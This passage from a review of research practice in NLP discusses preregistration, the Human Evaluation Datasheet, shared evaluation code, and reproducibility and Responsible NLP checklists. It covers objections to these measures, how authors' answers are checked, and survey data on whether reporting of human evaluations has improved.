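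*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) selects 20 questions from the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) and notes that researchers can answer most of the datasheet before a study begins. Researchers may still depart from a preregistered plan, but readers can see that they did.

Preregistration suits studies with a clear hypothesis, but many evaluations of natural language generation (NLG) don't have one. For evaluations without one, van der Lee and colleagues recommend describing the patterns in the data without presenting the analysis as a test of a hypothesis. They noted in 2019 that preregistration was still uncommon in the field.

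Shared evaluation code could prevent errors in carrying out an experiment. Groups that write their own programs to shuffle texts, assign them to raters and calculate scores can each make different mistakes. With a common program, researchers would need to find and fix a mistake only once. But an undetected mistake would affect every study that used the program, so the program would need careful testing. It would also need maintenance, since Plátek and colleagues could reuse a rating form only because the original researchers had saved a snapshot of all its software.

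Researchers have little incentive to share code of any kind. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) covers 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. For 46% of them, the authors said they had linked to their code. At the two conferences with reviewers' scores, reviewers rated these papers 0.30 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale than papers whose authors said they had not. But across all four conferences, papers with and without code were accepted at nearly the same rate.

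### Making results comparable

To make scores comparable, researchers would need both standard names for quality criteria and a rating method that gives similar results when different people use it.

One way to find a repeatable evaluation method is to test candidates before many groups adopt them. Two laboratories could use the same form and instructions on the same outputs, each with its own raters, and recommend the method only if their rankings agreed. ReproHum's laboratories did something similar, but only after the original papers were published. Comparing paraphrases proved far more repeatable than counting redundancies, which suggests that such a test would distinguish more repeatable methods from less repeatable ones.

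Passing such a test would not show that a method works everywhere. The test would have to include systems about as close in quality as those researchers later want to compare. That is a lot of work for a single paper, but it makes more sense for a shared task, whose organisers may use the same method on many systems for several years.

### The objections

The most obvious objection to HEDS is the time it takes to complete. The third version has 62 questions for an experiment with one criterion, and users answer 21 of them again for each additional criterion. The invented study has three criteria, so its datasheet would need 104 answers. Belz and Thomson accept that completing it is a burden, particularly the first time, but report that it becomes much lighter with practice and consider the benefits far greater. They base this on experience and give no timings. Many answers take a single click,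 and a group that evaluates each new version of its system in the same way can reuse most of them.

Page limits are a weaker objection, because authors can put the details in an appendix. In Mei and colleagues' sample, 67% of papers already had at least some information about the human evaluation in an appendix. Readers and reviewers may not look there, which is a more serious problem. Magnusson and colleagues suggest using the published checklist as an index to where each detail appears in the paper. They would also let authors submit code, appendices and checklists a week after the main deadline.

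Developers who release new models quickly may have little time to document each evaluation. Mei and colleagues accept that teams may reasonably put speed first, but argue that any human evaluation needs a basic description and that authors should openly state what they sacrificed. Dhar and colleagues found that the release blog for Qwen3-4B-Base contained only a limited set of evaluations in the first week after the model's release. A full report published months later is of little use to someone who must choose a model that week.

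A single standard can also be a poor fit for some research. Authors told Magnusson and colleagues that the older checklist was less relevant to work on human language processing, and in that track 34% of answers were "not applicable", compared with 19% overall. Most forms allow for such cases. HEDS has "other" and "not applicable" options for many questions, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues don't expect an agreement figure when only one person rated each item.

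Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that requests to report demographic details should not push authors to collect sensitive information that they don't need or cannot store safely.

Standards can also become outdated as systems change. Gehrmann and colleagues recommend that researchers keep correcting datasets and their documentation, and retire a dataset when a better one exists. The same approach would suit datasheets and lists of criteria.

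### Who uses the forms, and who checks them?

The use of HEDS is hard to measure because the online form saves answers only on the user's own computer, so there is no automatic count of completed datasheets. In 2021 Shimorina and Belz planned a public collection of them. The clearest evidence of use comes from the ReproGen and ReproNLP shared tasks, in which researchers used the datasheets to check that a repetition matched the original experiment. These tasks show that people can complete the form, but give little indication of how often authors choose to do so for an ordinary paper.

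The Responsible NLP Checklist is far more widely used because authors must complete it when they submit a paper. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), reviewers use the answers, and incorrect or misleading ones can lead to rejection without a full review. Under ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, reviewers may draw the editor's attention to a badly completed checklist but should not send the paper for a full ethics review for that reason alone. Mei and colleagues say reviewers rarely check whether the answers are accurate.

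Authors' answers to the older NLP Reproducibility Checklist may not all be reliable, so checking them matters. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but papers with "yes" to every question were accepted less often than that trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors answered "yes" throughout just to get through the form.

They also cite figures from NeurIPS 2019, a machine learning conference, where 38.8% of authors said they had provided code but reviewers confirmed it for only 27.7%. If the same proportion of "yes" answers was wrong in their own data, about a third of the papers would actually have code, not 46%.

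Since EMNLP 2025, accepted papers have included their completed checklists as an appendix, outside the page limit. ACL Rolling Review expects that authors will be more careful when others can see their answers. Readers can now check those answers against the paper, which reviewers may not have had time to do.

### Has reporting improved?

Magnusson and colleagues compared the 2020 and 2021 answers to the older checklist with a hand check of 50 EMNLP 2018 papers, which predate it. Authors seemed to report eight of ten details more often than before. But the earlier figures came from people who read the papers and the later ones from the authors, so part of the increase may come from authors judging their own papers generously. Rates hardly changed over the following year. The checklist covers little of human evaluation, since its only question about annotators concerned the collection of new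 data.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues provide better evidence because they used the same method for papers published before and after the Responsible NLP Checklist was introduced. The table shows the share of annotation tasks for which papers reported each detail. The agreement figures are the survey's counts divided by the number of tasks.

| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines released | 20% | 40% |
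| Total number of raters | 49% | 68% |
| Number of raters per item | 69% | 63% |
| Exact pay | 18% | 32% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 18% | 26% |
| Training | 13% | 21% |
| Measure of agreement | 34% | 42% |

Only about half of these tasks were evaluations of a system's output, and papers describe such evaluations less fully than they describe how datasets were built. The table therefore shows a trend in annotation generally, and the levels for human evaluation alone are probably lower.

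Changes in who does the rating may explain some of the improvement. Crowdsourcing fell from 47% of tasks to 25%, and the total number of raters is easier to report for a team of three students than for a changing group of online workers. This shift does not explain why the release of guidelines doubled, because researchers can release guidelines whoever the raters are.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist had a substantial immediate effect on reporting. They calculated the share of applicable details that papers reported for each task, extended the 2018 to 2021 trend into later years, and compared this projection with actual reporting. Reporting rose slightly in 2022 but then improved more slowly than projected.

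Reporting levelled off at about the same time for model evaluations and new datasets, so the shift towards model evaluations after 2022 could have lowered the average but cannot fully explain the levelling off. The checklist may have formalised what many authors had already begun to do, since a similar one had appeared at NeurIPS in 2021.

The checklist may still have helped the conferences that were behind. ACL and especially NAACL started with poorer reporting than EMNLP, and the three became more alike after 2022. However, ACL and NAACL had been catching up before then, and there was no comparable group of conferences without a checklist. With only four years of data on either side, it is also hard to separate the checklist's effect from other changes in the field. The survey ends in 2025, the year EMNLP began publishing the checklist answers, so it can't show whether publishing them makes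 authors report more.
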